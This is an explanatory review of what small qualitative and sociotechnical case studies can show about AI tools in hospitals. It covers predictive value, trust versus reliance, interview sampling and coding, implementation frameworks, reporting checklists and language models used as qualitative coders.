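# Qualitative Studies of AI Tools in Clinics: What Small Sociotechnical Case Studies Can and Cannot Establish

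## What accuracy tests leave out and why clinics are studied

In a qualitative study of clinical AI, researchers examine how doctors, nurses and other staff work with an AI tool in a real hospital or clinic. They interview staff, watch them work, read protocols and meeting notes, and interpret what people said and did, with little counting. Many of these studies are case studies, which are in-depth studies of one or a few real settings that draw on several sources of evidence. The research often takes place during a pilot, a limited trial of the tool in real work before the hospital decides whether to use it more widely.

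A technical evaluation compares a model's output with a reference standard, the best available answer for each case, such as a biopsy result or the joint reading of several specialists. Most research in the field is closer to this kind. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 were about diagnostic interpretation, and only 11 were designed to examine how an organisation put the tool to use. About 86% of the 140 studies reported a favourable result, but usually on a short-term task such as reading a set of images, and the reviewers warn against treating that percentage as an estimate of clinical benefit.

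### Where the tools enter the work

Image readers are the most established kind of clinical AI. They analyse an X-ray, scan or photograph and mark suspected findings. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025; radiology accounted for 77.5% of authorisations from 2023 onwards. They caution that authorisation does not mean adoption, because the register lists the devices companies are allowed to sell, and hospitals may use considerably fewer. An image reader may run before anyone opens the scan and move a suspected stroke up the queue, or it may serve as a second reader alongside the radiologist. The person who must respond is sometimes an emergency physician or neurologist who does not read scans for a living.

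Risk-alert software uses vital signs, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses from the electronic health record to compute the chance that a patient is, for example, developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If that chance exceeds a chosen threshold, the software sends a message to a nurse or doctor, who hasn't asked for it and is probably busy with another patient. In a survey by ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health-technology policy, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

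The newest assistants are built on language models and produce text. A note-writing assistant records the conversation in the consulting room and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. A question-answering assistant answers questions that a clinician types before, during or after the visit. Figures on how widely these assistants are used are imprecise. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in the health record in 2024, but that figure covers every sort of text-producing tool. Qualitative work is already the norm for this kind of tool. Of the 11 studies of documentation and administration that Strong and colleagues found, nine included interviews, observation or open comments. Only four scored the output against a correct answer, probably in part because a good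 note has no single correct wording.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three measures matter most for tools that give a yes-or-no answer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends on prevalence, the share of people in the tested group who have it.

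Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients of whom 5% have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 45 of the 50 sick patients and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy ones. The positive predictive value is therefore 45 out of 140, or about 32%. In general,

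$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value rises to 90% in a group where half the people are sick and drops to about 8% where 1% are. A developer who tests on a dataset with a high proportion of sick patients can therefore report a value much higher than the tool will achieve on a ward where fewer patients are sick, even if the test was done correctly.

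Two in three of the alerts a nurse receives are false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much effort each check takes, which none of the three measures includes. A nurse may hardly notice having to retake a blood pressure, but if a check means calling a doctor from another floor at night, people will start to find reasons not to call.

### From a correct output to a treated patient

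A correct flag helps a patient only if staff see it, believe it, have something useful to do about it, and do it. Losses at each step compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff see 80% of the 45 true flags above in time, believe 75% of those they see, and act on two-thirds of those they believe. Then 18 of the 50 sick patients get treatment because of the tool. Raising the model's sensitivity to 95% would increase that number to 19. Keeping the same model but ensuring that staff saw every flag in time would increase it to 22 or 23.

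Real losses won't match this sum exactly, since staff will believe the obvious cases more readily and would have caught some of them anyway. Still, the sum shows why a more accurate model can leave patients no better off. Strong and colleagues likewise argue that detection need not improve outcomes if thresholds, staffing, escalation routes and access to treatment stay the same.

The losses that occur after the output are the main subject of sociotechnical research, which studies a tool together with the people, tasks, rules and infrastructure around it. According to *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities*, the word "sociotechnical" dates from the 1950s, when Eric Trist, Fred Emery and others at the Tavistock Institute in London were studying productivity in coal mines. They held that an employer could arrange machinery and teamwork so that each suited the other.

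*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) defines sociotechnical challenges as mismatches between how a machine-learning tool functions and the structure of care practices, meaning the norms, habits of interpretation and physical facilities that staff draw on in their work. The researchers spent more than 100 hours observing an English social-welfare organisation that was introducing a tool to prevent falls among older adults, and held 53 interviews there. They then reviewed 22 published studies that had followed tools over time, and ran five workshops with 15 practitioners. They identified 11 challenges, most of which arise between the tool producing an output and staff acting on it.

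Some problems arise before the tool produces any output. One hospital changed its troponin assay, a blood test for heart damage, while it was installing a warning system for deteriorating patients, so the values going into the model no longer matched the scale it required. Elsewhere, a tool generated good medical histories that never reached the doctors because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Staff trust a tool less when they can see something the model has no data on, such as how ill a patient looks, or when they are deciding a different question from the one it answers. Child-welfare workers, for example, were worried about a child's immediate safety, but their tool predicted whether the family would come back to the service in the long run.

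Staff in the falls programme tried to choose which service to offer by looking at the factors that weighed most in a prediction. The factors predicted falls well enough for the model to use, but the approach failed because many of them were things a care service could not change.

Reinmund and colleagues trace such trouble partly to what users do after launch, when they improvise, help one another and depart from the intended script. They argue against two simpler explanations that place the cause in the design, namely that designers misunderstand social life and that technology is too rigid for it. If they are right, some mismatches arise only after people have worked with the tool for a while, so no test before launch could catch them. They call their model of these processes provisional. Their list of challenges is best read as a guide to where to look, because their method could not show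 how often each one occurs.

Workflow is the sequence of tasks, handovers and records through which staff deliver care. Sittig and Singh, in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, treat workflow and communication as one of eight interdependent dimensions of any health computer system. The others include hardware, clinical content, the organisation's policies and outside regulation. Integration is how far a hospital has built a tool into its existing records, routines and responsibilities. An alert that appears in the patient's record and that a named nurse must answer is well integrated, whereas even an accurate score is hardly integrated if it sits on a separate website with its own password and nobody is assigned to check it.

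### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much users say they trust a tool, while reliance is how much they act on its output. Researchers can study stated trust through interviews and questionnaires, but they need observation, computer logs or an experiment to study reliance.

Clinicians' stated trust in AI and their actual reliance on it are measured with different evidence, and each can mislead about the other. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, which included a survey of 57 acute care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients on a ward and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. These answers describe attitudes and don't show what the same clinicians do in practice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment that measured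 behavior. When the AI was right and the dermatologists had first answered incorrectly, they switched to its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both trust in AI recommendations and acceptance of them. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with an AI recommendation that was deliberately wrong in 11. On a seven-point scale, the participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). The trust ratings alone could have led a reader to conclude that these clinicians could tell bad advice from good and would be safe with the tool.

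This was an online exercise with a paid panel, and nobody's health was at stake. The tool was also wrong more than half the time, which is worse than any tool a hospital should buy. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the acceptance rate of half is, if anything, an underestimate. The size of the gap may well be different in a clinic. But because such a gap can exist, "the staff trust it" and "the staff use it well" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

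Few studies measure both stated trust and reliance. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of the 140 studies they reviewed measured trust, 41 by asking people and 17 by observing behaviour. They judged the literature too uneven to establish the direction or size of the gap between stated trust and reliance. Only five (11%) of the studies covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and actions together. More reliance is not always better, because a doctor who follows wrong advice is also relying on the tool.

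### Hospital computers before AI

Researchers were studying clinics in this way long before the current tools existed. Georgiou and Whetton (2010), in *Broadening the Socio-Technical Horizons of Health Informatics*, trace the approach to people who wanted to know why so many early health information systems had limited success. The best-known example concerns computerised order entry, software in which doctors type drug orders instead of writing them by hand. Published studies had credited it with cutting medication errors by up to 81%. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, asked whether it could also contribute to such errors.

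*Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005) describes a study at one teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004 that combined 32 interviews, five focus groups, shadowing of doctors and nurses, and a survey of 261 house staff, the hospital's junior doctors. The interviews supplied questions for the focus groups, the focus groups guided what the observers watched for, and the survey then quantified the findings. The study identified 22 types of error risk. One came from a screen that listed drugs in the units the pharmacy stocked. Junior doctors who seldom prescribed a drug mistook the stock unit for a normal dose; between 73% and 82% had done so at least once in three months. The display matched the pharmacy's stock, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed this risk.

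Carolyn Clancy, then head of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, observed in *Patient Safety/Quality* that the study described one hospital's experience with one product. Its percentages also rely on doctors' memories, and it has no error rate for paper prescribing to compare them with, so it cannot show whether the software did more harm than good.

*The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) partly addresses the first objection. After 390 hours of observation at five hospitals, the team had identified nine types of unintended consequence, including an "illusion of communication", the belief that the right person will see an order because it has been entered into the computer. They then surveyed 176 hospitals by telephone. In that survey, 88% of respondents rated workflow problems as moderately to very important, and 47% rated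 new kinds of error that way. The survey showed how widely hospitals recognised the problems found in the fieldwork, though it reached one informant per hospital and fewer than half of the eligible hospitals.

Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, compared mortality in the 13 months before one hospital installed a commercial order-entry system with mortality in the five months after. Adjusted for other influences on mortality, the odds of a patient dying were 3.28 times as high after the installation. A second hospital put the same system into its children's intensive care unit, and Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in mortality over 13 months. Leaders of the hospitals had talked between the two installations. The second hospital prepared standard sets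 of orders to save time at the keyboard, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

Both studies compare one unit with its own past, which makes it hard to tell whether those measures explain the difference, though Del Beccaro and colleagues credit them with it. The experts brought together in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) called the two studies almost non-comparable. They concluded more modestly that the effect of such a system often depends more on the organisation around it than on the particular technology.

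The death rate at the first hospital could show that something had gone wrong but not what. Conversations between people who had lived through the installation produced a list of likely causes, but they could not have produced an odds ratio. A hospital trying out an AI tool today can get the same two kinds of evidence, usually as a sensitivity figure from the developer and a few conversations with staff. The question is what twenty interviews and an accuracy score can each show that the other cannot.

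## How a small qualitative study is designed and analysed

The conclusions that twenty interviews can support depend on whom the researchers chose, what they asked, and how they reduced hours of talk to a few findings. These steps have no fixed formula like the one for calculating sensitivity, and two competent teams studying the same clinic can produce different accounts.

In *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026) took most of the usual steps and described them in detail. They studied a chatbot they call ChatAI in a government hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. Staff typed questions into their phones, and the chatbot looked up duty rosters, drug information and hospital guidelines. The hospital launched it for general use in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025.

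### The question and the site

Qualitative research suits questions about how and why, such as why night nurses answer fewer alerts than day nurses. The question determines how far the case extends. Yeow and colleagues wanted to know which of the hospital's circumstances made the chatbot hard to sustain, so they studied its users and also the innovation centre that ran the project and the start-up that built the software. A doctor on the ward would have noticed only that the chatbot gave the wrong person to call. By looking beyond the users, the researchers learned that its rosters went out of date in 2024 because the hospital had moved to a new roster app. The app could not connect to the chatbot, partly because of a government list of approved web domains.

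Most researchers study a hospital that will give them access, and few pick a site at random. Yeow's team, for example, accepted an invitation. A hospital that pays for an AI pilot and then lets interviewers in is probably more confident about new technology than most. Some teams instead choose cases that differ from one another. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) studied six varied technology programmes in British health and social care, from video consultations to GPS trackers for people with cognitive impairment. A difficulty that appears in such different programmes is less likely to come from the quirks of one product.

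### Choosing whom to interview

Qualitative researchers mostly use purposive sampling, which means they pick people for what they are likely to know and try to cover the range of roles and opinions. A random sample of sixteen could easily leave out the one pharmacist who keeps the drug list up to date. Yeow and colleagues interviewed seven doctors, three nurses, two pharmacists, three members of the innovation centre and one leader from the company. They also used snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest other people to interview. Snowballing reaches people whom a staff list would not identify, such as the nurse everyone goes to when the software goes wrong. It can also keep a study inside one circle of friends, so a sensible precaution is to ask each interviewee for a colleague who would disagree with them.

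People who like a tool are the easiest to recruit because they are the ones using it. They can explain how it fits into their day, but people who tried it and gave up know more about why it might fail. Yeow and colleagues took care to include less active users, but all 12 of their clinicians were still users, and the hospital had bought only 1,000 licences for some 6,000 staff. The study probably doesn't include doctors who ignored the offer of a licence, though their reasons would help explain why so few people used the chatbot at first.

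Because the researchers choose people for their differences, the proportions in the sample mean little. If they deliberately recruited five critics among their twelve interviewees, that number reflects their recruitment, not how common criticism is in the clinic.

### Interviews, observation and documents

Most studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher works from a guide of topics and open questions but follows up on whatever the interviewee raises. Asking "Do you trust the alerts?" produces a statement about trust, whereas "Tell me about the last alert you had" produces an account of an event that the interviewer can ask about step by step. Yeow's team revised its guide based on the first interviews. This lets researchers pursue a surprise, but it also means that the earliest interviewees never heard some of the later questions, so their silence on those topics is not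 evidence of what they thought.

In a pilot, researchers can interview people before the tool arrives and again after they have worked with it. Without the first round, staff and researchers may blame the tool for problems that existed before it. Ammenwerth, Iller and Mahler (2006), in *IT-adoption and the interaction of task, technology and individuals*, looked back at the introduction of nursing-documentation software on four wards of the University Hospitals of Heidelberg. The evaluators had given nurses questionnaires and audited patient records about three months before each launch and again afterwards. On the children's ward, nurses complained about the time the software took, and the audits showed that their documentation had already been incomplete before it arrived. The researchers concluded that some of the trouble blamed on the software came from a poor fit between the nurses and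 the task, because the nurses saw little benefit in the detailed records that the program now forced them to keep. Interviews alone would probably not have revealed this, because they took place in 2002, more than a year after the launch.

Yeow and colleagues began interviewing about three months after the hospital-wide launch, so they had no first round of interviews for it. They were still interviewing after the shutdown, when everyone knew the outcome. They therefore checked the order of events against the minutes of 19 project meetings. Checking a finding against sources or methods with different weaknesses is called triangulation. Minutes are less prone to hindsight than memory, but they contain only what the project team chose to record.

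Observation picks up details that people don't think to mention, such as a login that takes four attempts or a risk score copied onto a sticky note. It is also slow. Greenhalgh and colleagues observed for more than 400 hours, over up to three years, and also drew on 165 interviews and 200 documents. Staff may behave better while someone is watching, and an observer who comes only on weekdays doesn't see what happens at weekends.

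The researchers then transcribe the recordings and remove names. Transcripts don't capture tone of voice, and "oh, it's marvellous" can be sarcastic, so it helps if the interviewer also takes part in the analysis.

### From raw words to a theme

In thematic analysis, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to stretches of text. They then group the codes into themes, which are patterns of meaning relevant to the research question. In the following invented passage, a nurse talks about a sepsis alert during a pilot.

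> "It goes off, I go and look at her, and she's sitting up eating her lunch. I still have to put a reason in the box. So I do the boxes at the end of the shift, all in one go. Nobody's ever asked me about them. If it was something real, I'd have seen it by then anyway."

The table shows two codings of the same text, one based on its own words and one on FITT, a framework that sorts problems by the fit between individuals, task and technology.

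| Invented words | Code drawn from the words | Code under FITT |
|---|---|---|
| "she's sitting up eating her lunch" | Alert for a patient who looks well | Task and technology |
| "I still have to put a reason in the box" | False alarm creates paperwork | Task and technology |
| "I do the boxes at the end of the shift" | Nurse enters reasons late | Individual and task |
| "Nobody's ever asked me about them" | No one reads the reasons | Individual and task |
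| "I'd have seen it by then anyway" | Own eyes come first | Individual and technology |

One theme that could cover these codes is "the alert adds work and no information". A manager who accepted it would shorten the form or raise the alert's threshold. A rival theme is "nurses protect their own judgement from the alert". If that is right, nurses fill in the boxes late as a way of resisting the alert, and a shorter form would not change this. The whole passage fits both themes. To choose between them, the researchers would need to know whether this nurse also leaves other forms to the end of the shift, whether experienced nurses delay more than new ones, or whether anyone fills in the box promptly when the alert turns out to be right. Her last sentence is a claim about patients, and coding the passage cannot show whether it is true.

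In inductive coding, researchers draw codes from the words of the interviews. This can turn up something nobody expected, though what a coder notices still depends on the coder. In deductive coding, researchers code to a framework, a list of categories fixed in advance, which makes studies easier to compare. Yeow and colleagues used both methods. One researcher coded the interviews inductively, a second coded several transcripts independently, and they agreed on a common set of codes. The team noticed how social and technical matters intertwined, so they recoded everything to an existing framework and discussed differences until they reached consensus.

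The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed a different approach, reflexive thematic analysis. In a post on their work, Glessmer (2026) explains that it treats the researcher's subjectivity as a resource, not a bias to remove. It also holds that nobody can code "accurately", because meaning is not fixed in the data, and that combining the approach with a search for consensus between coders makes no methodological sense. Researchers should instead explain how their own background shaped their interpretation.

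Even those who reject that premise have reason not to treat agreement between coders as a test of truth. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, had a panel code a focus group of seven patients and members of the public, using ten codes on each stretch of speech. One panel member coded the transcript, and a second reviewed that coding and marked disagreements. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

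$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two other analysts then applied the same codes without seeing the panel's work, and their kappas against the panel were only 0.25 and 0.42. The panel had an advantage because it had written the codes, but the gap suggests that much of the 0.93 came from one person seeing another's coding. High agreement shows only that people applied a rule in the same way, and the rule itself may be poor.

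Researchers can also take their interpretation back to participants, which is called member checking. Yeow's team sent an outline to the innovation centre and asked staff there whether it matched their experience. The clinicians who had stopped using the chatbot did not get a chance to object. Approval is useful evidence that participants recognise the account, but people also reject true accounts that they find unflattering. The Heidelberg nurses might well have disputed the finding that their view of record-keeping was part of the problem.

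### What the frameworks direct attention to

Ammenwerth and colleagues built FITT around three pairings: individuals need the skill and motivation to use the technology, the technology must support the task, and individuals must be willing to do the task. The last pairing, which earlier models left out, explains, for example, why some doctors object to typing their own orders however good the software is. FITT has no separate category for the organisation and includes it under the individual or the task.

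Greenhalgh and colleagues developed the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) from their six programmes and a review of 28 earlier frameworks. Its seven domains are the patient's condition, the technology, the value proposition (who gains from the tool, and whether the gain is worth the cost), the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context of policy and regulation, and how these all adapt to one another over time. Researchers judge each domain to be simple, complicated or complex. Programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. The team meant the framework to prompt discussion and warned against using it as a checklist.

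In *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking* (2014), Davis, Challenger and colleagues draw a work system as a hexagon whose corners are goals, people, processes, technology, infrastructure and culture, surrounded by regulation, stakeholders and finance. A change at one corner may require changes at the others. Yeow and colleagues used this framework.

The choice of framework affects the diagnosis. Yeow and colleagues classed ChatAI's loss of its roster data as a misalignment between technology and infrastructure, triggered by regulation. Under FITT it would be a worsening fit between task and technology. Under NASSS it would fall partly under the wider context and partly under adaptation over time. The NASSS questions about value would also draw attention to a separate problem, that senior doctors had an office computer and saw no need for a chatbot.

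Researchers who use a framework therefore risk finding the factors it names because they are looking for them. In an example from outside medicine, Davis and colleagues compared their own analysis of the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster with one that used Accimap, another method for analysing accidents. The main causes were much the same, but the hexagon, which has corners for goals and culture, gave more detail on goals and prevailing attitudes, while Accimap represented regulators and outside agencies more explicitly.

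The risk is greatest when the same framework supplies both the interview questions and the codes. Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, reviewed 57 studies, of which 35 used NASSS to collect data and 41 to analyse it. For example, in *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care*, the framework's seven domains organised both the interview guide and the results. If an interviewer asks everyone about regulation, they will all say something about it, and it will appear among the findings. Almost all the studies in the review reported barriers or enablers in several domains. The reviewers take this as a sign that implementation is highly complex. It may be, but interviews that cover all seven domains would tend to produce the same result even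 if it were not.

A study does not have to find something for every category in its framework. Yeow and colleagues reported finding nothing under "culture", and acknowledged that another framework might have brought out the power relations between managers and clinicians. But they stretched the infrastructure category, which Davis and colleagues describe as physical, to cover shared folders and a roster app. Ammenwerth and colleagues could place every aspect they found of their wards in FITT. As they rightly note, this does not prove the framework complete, because categories broad enough to hold any problem will fit whatever a study finds.

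To reduce the risk of overlooking something, Davis and colleagues tell analysts to look for corners of the hexagon with little evidence, add factors missing from the framework, and ask stakeholders what has been left out. Coding inductively first also helps, because analysts can then see which codes do not fit the framework.

### How many interviews are enough

Researchers most often justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews yield nothing new. The idea comes from grounded theory, a method from the 1960s for building theory out of data. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* lists ten common misperceptions, including the belief that all qualitative research requires saturation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a rough guide of 12 to 20 interviews for a fairly uniform group,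 but an AI pilot rarely involves one. Yeow's sixteen interviewees belonged to at least five groups and included two pharmacists and two senior doctors, so the study could not establish saturation among pharmacists.

The critics' first complaint is that saturation is vague. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four approaches to it, which differ in whether they concern data collection, analysis or theory. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* gives different definitions of when a study reaches saturation, including when two interviews in a row produce no new second-level theme, when the codebook has almost stopped changing, and when every code has come up once. A team could meet one of these definitions well before another. Saturation also depends on the coder. Someone who codes to seven fixed domains will stop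 finding new ones as soon as each has an example, perhaps after three interviews.

Reflexive researchers raise a deeper objection. They hold that analysts create themes, so there is no fixed set of them to exhaust. *Chinese people's experience of cancer in the UK* makes this argument and justifies its sample on other grounds.

Those other grounds are usually information power, which *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) proposed as an alternative. The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer people the study needs. Five things reduce the number: a narrow aim, participants with very specific experience, an established theory, good conversations in the interviews, and an analysis that examines single cases in depth instead of comparing many.

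Information power requires researchers to give reasons for their sample size, which a bare claim of saturation does not. But it sets no threshold, and the researchers judge their own study on all five points. In *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia, the researchers went through the five points and concluded that 17 participants were enough, although one point they listed, that their analysis compared cases, calls for more participants on Malterud's model. They then added that the last three interviews had produced no new codes, which is a saturation argument. Another weakness is that the model accepts fewer participants when a study uses theory. A team that relies on a framework may therefore stop after fewer interviews, which makes it less likely to meet someone whose experience does not fit the framework.

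Neither concept measures how likely a hospital's sample was to include anyone who had run into a particular problem.

### Who pays, who recruits and who built the tool

People shape what they say to suit the listener. A nurse whose manager picked her for an interview may wonder whether the manager will hear what she said, and a doctor talking to the engineer who designed the tool may hold back out of politeness. A developer that pays for the study may influence which questions the researchers ask and whether an unfavourable report is published. Such studies can still be useful, because insiders get access and understand what they are looking at.

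Yeow and colleagues told participants that withdrawing would not affect their work, training or career assessment. They acknowledged that people might still have given socially acceptable answers, but thought the tone and content of the interviews did not suggest this. That is weak evidence, because a tactful answer sounds much like a sincere one. In a project that failed, the more likely distortion is in how people assign blame. Yeow and colleagues attribute much of the failure to outside rules and changes in other hospital systems, and the innovation centre could comfortably accept that account when they asked it to check the findings. The account may well be right, and the minutes support the sequence of events, but the centre's check adds little evidence for it.

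Researchers' position in relation to what they study can be harder to spot. The Heidelberg paper lists the hospitals' department of psychiatry as an author affiliation, and the two psychiatric wards were among those that adopted the software easily. The questionnaires and audits make it unlikely that this connection produced the result, but readers should know about it. Greenhalgh's team used action research, in which researchers help to bring about the change they are studying. They worked with a social care organisation to introduce and adapt the GPS trackers, and so learned how much adjustment each device needed. The trackers might have fared worse in another borough without researchers to help.

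### What the reporting checklists ask for

Reporting checklists help readers see how a study was designed and analysed. COREQ (2007, 32 items) covers interviews and focus groups. Researchers who follow it report who the interviewers were, how they knew the participants, how many people refused to take part, how many researchers coded the data and whether participants gave feedback on the findings. SRQR (2014, 21 items) applies to qualitative research of any kind. It covers the approach and the reasons for it, the researchers' characteristics, the context, the sampling strategy and the sources of funding. COREQ's items on saturation and the number of coders suit some methods better than others, and researchers using a reflexive approach can hardly give a useful answer to them.

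DECIDE-AI is for small evaluations of AI tools in live care, whatever their design. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, drew it up with 151 experts from 18 countries. Of its 27 items, 17 are specific to AI and 10 apply to most studies. They ask for:

- the version of the tool and any changes to it during the study
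- how the researchers recruited and trained the users
- where the tool's output entered the workflow, and how the workflow changed
- how often users agreed with the tool, and why they departed from it
- errors, harms and users' learning curves
- who funded the study, and what part any company played

The experts left out users' trust because the field has no accepted way to measure it. A report can therefore satisfy every item without covering stated trust, although the item on agreement calls for evidence about reliance.

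Yeow and colleagues write that they followed COREQ to ensure transparency and rigour. Following COREQ can help with transparency, but it is not a sign of methodological quality. Vasey and colleagues give the same warning about their own guideline. For example, a vendor could recruit twelve enthusiasts, interview them itself and report all this truthfully. Its checklist would be complete, but its study would still be a poor guide to what the rest of the staff thought.

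### Language models as coders

Coding takes a long time, and some researchers now give part of the work to language models. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, an interview study of what patients want from clinical AI, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label the points in each response, merge similar labels into 16 codes, and propose themes. They ran the last step several times and chose among the resulting sets of themes. In *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Bai and Finkelstein (2026) tested a similar division of labour on three health studies, motivated by the time and effort that analysis by hand requires.

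*We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter with 419 signatories, including Clarke. Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter, summarises its three arguments: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research is work for humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, a Times Higher Education opinion piece opposing the letter, quotes its description of generative AI as "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis.

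Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) replied in *Beyond Binary Positions* that total rejection would close off new methods and isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. Trisha Greenhalgh, who led the work on NASSS, takes a middle position in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*. She shares the letter's worries about meaning, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify a blanket ban. For her, the important distinction is whether the human or the AI leads the analysis.

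The test by Hill and colleagues supplies some of the evidence that this argument lacks. They gave the focus-group transcript to the two human analysts and to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts for ChatGPT. Using the panel's ten codes, the models agreed with the panel on 93.5% of decisions and the humans on 92.7%. But each code applied to only about 8% of the stretches of speech, so a coder who applied no codes would have scored about 92%. Kappa, which would be zero for that coder, averaged 0.34 for both the models and the humans. The models did about as well as the humans, but both groups found only about a third of what the panel had marked.

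Hill's team also asked the two humans and three models to produce codes from scratch, and a researcher rated how closely these matched the panel's on a five-point scale. The humans averaged 3.6 and 4.1, and the models' averages fell between those scores. Only ChatGPT-5 passed the formal test of being no worse than the humans. The test had little power because there were only 14 codes to compare, and QualiGPT failed it despite scoring slightly above the humans' combined average. Only 1.2% of the quotations the models gave as evidence were invented, but the overall error rate was 12.4%, mostly because the models coded the researchers' own speech despite instructions not to. These results come from one transcript and from models available in October 2025, and newer models may do better.

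Supporters of the letter can fairly answer that these results don't apply to reflexive analysis, which has no correct answer for a model to match. Hill and colleagues described their coding rules as aligned with Braun and Clarke but scored everyone against a consensus, a combination that Braun and Clarke reject. The results do apply to framework coding, where the rules are set in advance and the work is mostly sorting. There is a reasonable case for using a model for that work, provided that someone checks each quotation against the transcript.

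The human analysts also put more emphasis on relationships and feelings, while the models put more on systems and procedures. The models mentioned AI more often too, even where the speaker's words had little to do with it. That bias would be especially troublesome in a study of an AI tool on a ward, where researchers are often trying to find out whether the tool is the problem at all.

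## Interview studies of clinicians who use AI tools

*Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 111 qualitative studies of clinical AI, of which 54 relied on interviews alone and only one on observation alone. In an interview-only study, researchers learn about the tool only from what people tell them. That is enough to support some findings but far too little for others, and both kinds often appear in the same paper.

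### A risk score without an instruction

Singapore General Hospital has routinely used a surgical risk score called CARES-ML since 2023. It runs inside the electronic health record and predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of an operation or need more than 24 hours of intensive care. Thai (2026) reports 27 interviews, held remotely between February and August 2025, with nurses and clinicians who had used the score at the hospital's Pre-Admission Center. The interview guide combined NASSS with the Technology Acceptance Model, which explains people's willingness to use a technology by how useful and easy to use they think it is. The researchers coded the interviews inductively and then sorted the codes into NASSS domains.

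The interviewees thought the score could help with ambiguous cases but saw little added value in routine ones. An accuracy test can easily miss this, because much of a risk model's measured accuracy probably comes from separating frail patients from fit ones, which an experienced nurse can often do on sight. The interviews don't establish that the score adds little in routine cases, since clinicians who say that a score only confirms their judgement may be wrong about how good their judgement is. To measure what the score adds, researchers would have to record each clinician's own estimate before showing the score, and then compare both with the patients' outcomes.

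The evidence is firmer on another complaint, that staff had no clear instruction on what to do with a score. If the software predicts that a patient will need intensive care, staff could book a bed, ask a senior anaesthetist to see the patient, postpone the operation, or note the result and carry on. The interviewees found the outputs too generic to guide such choices and came to see the score as a procedural step that did little for the patient. Unclear roles and professional hierarchy also made staff feel less responsible for acting on it. If the people who use a score cannot say what they should do with it, any instruction the hospital has issued is not working. Reading the hospital's protocols would show only whether it needs to write a rule or publicise an existing one.

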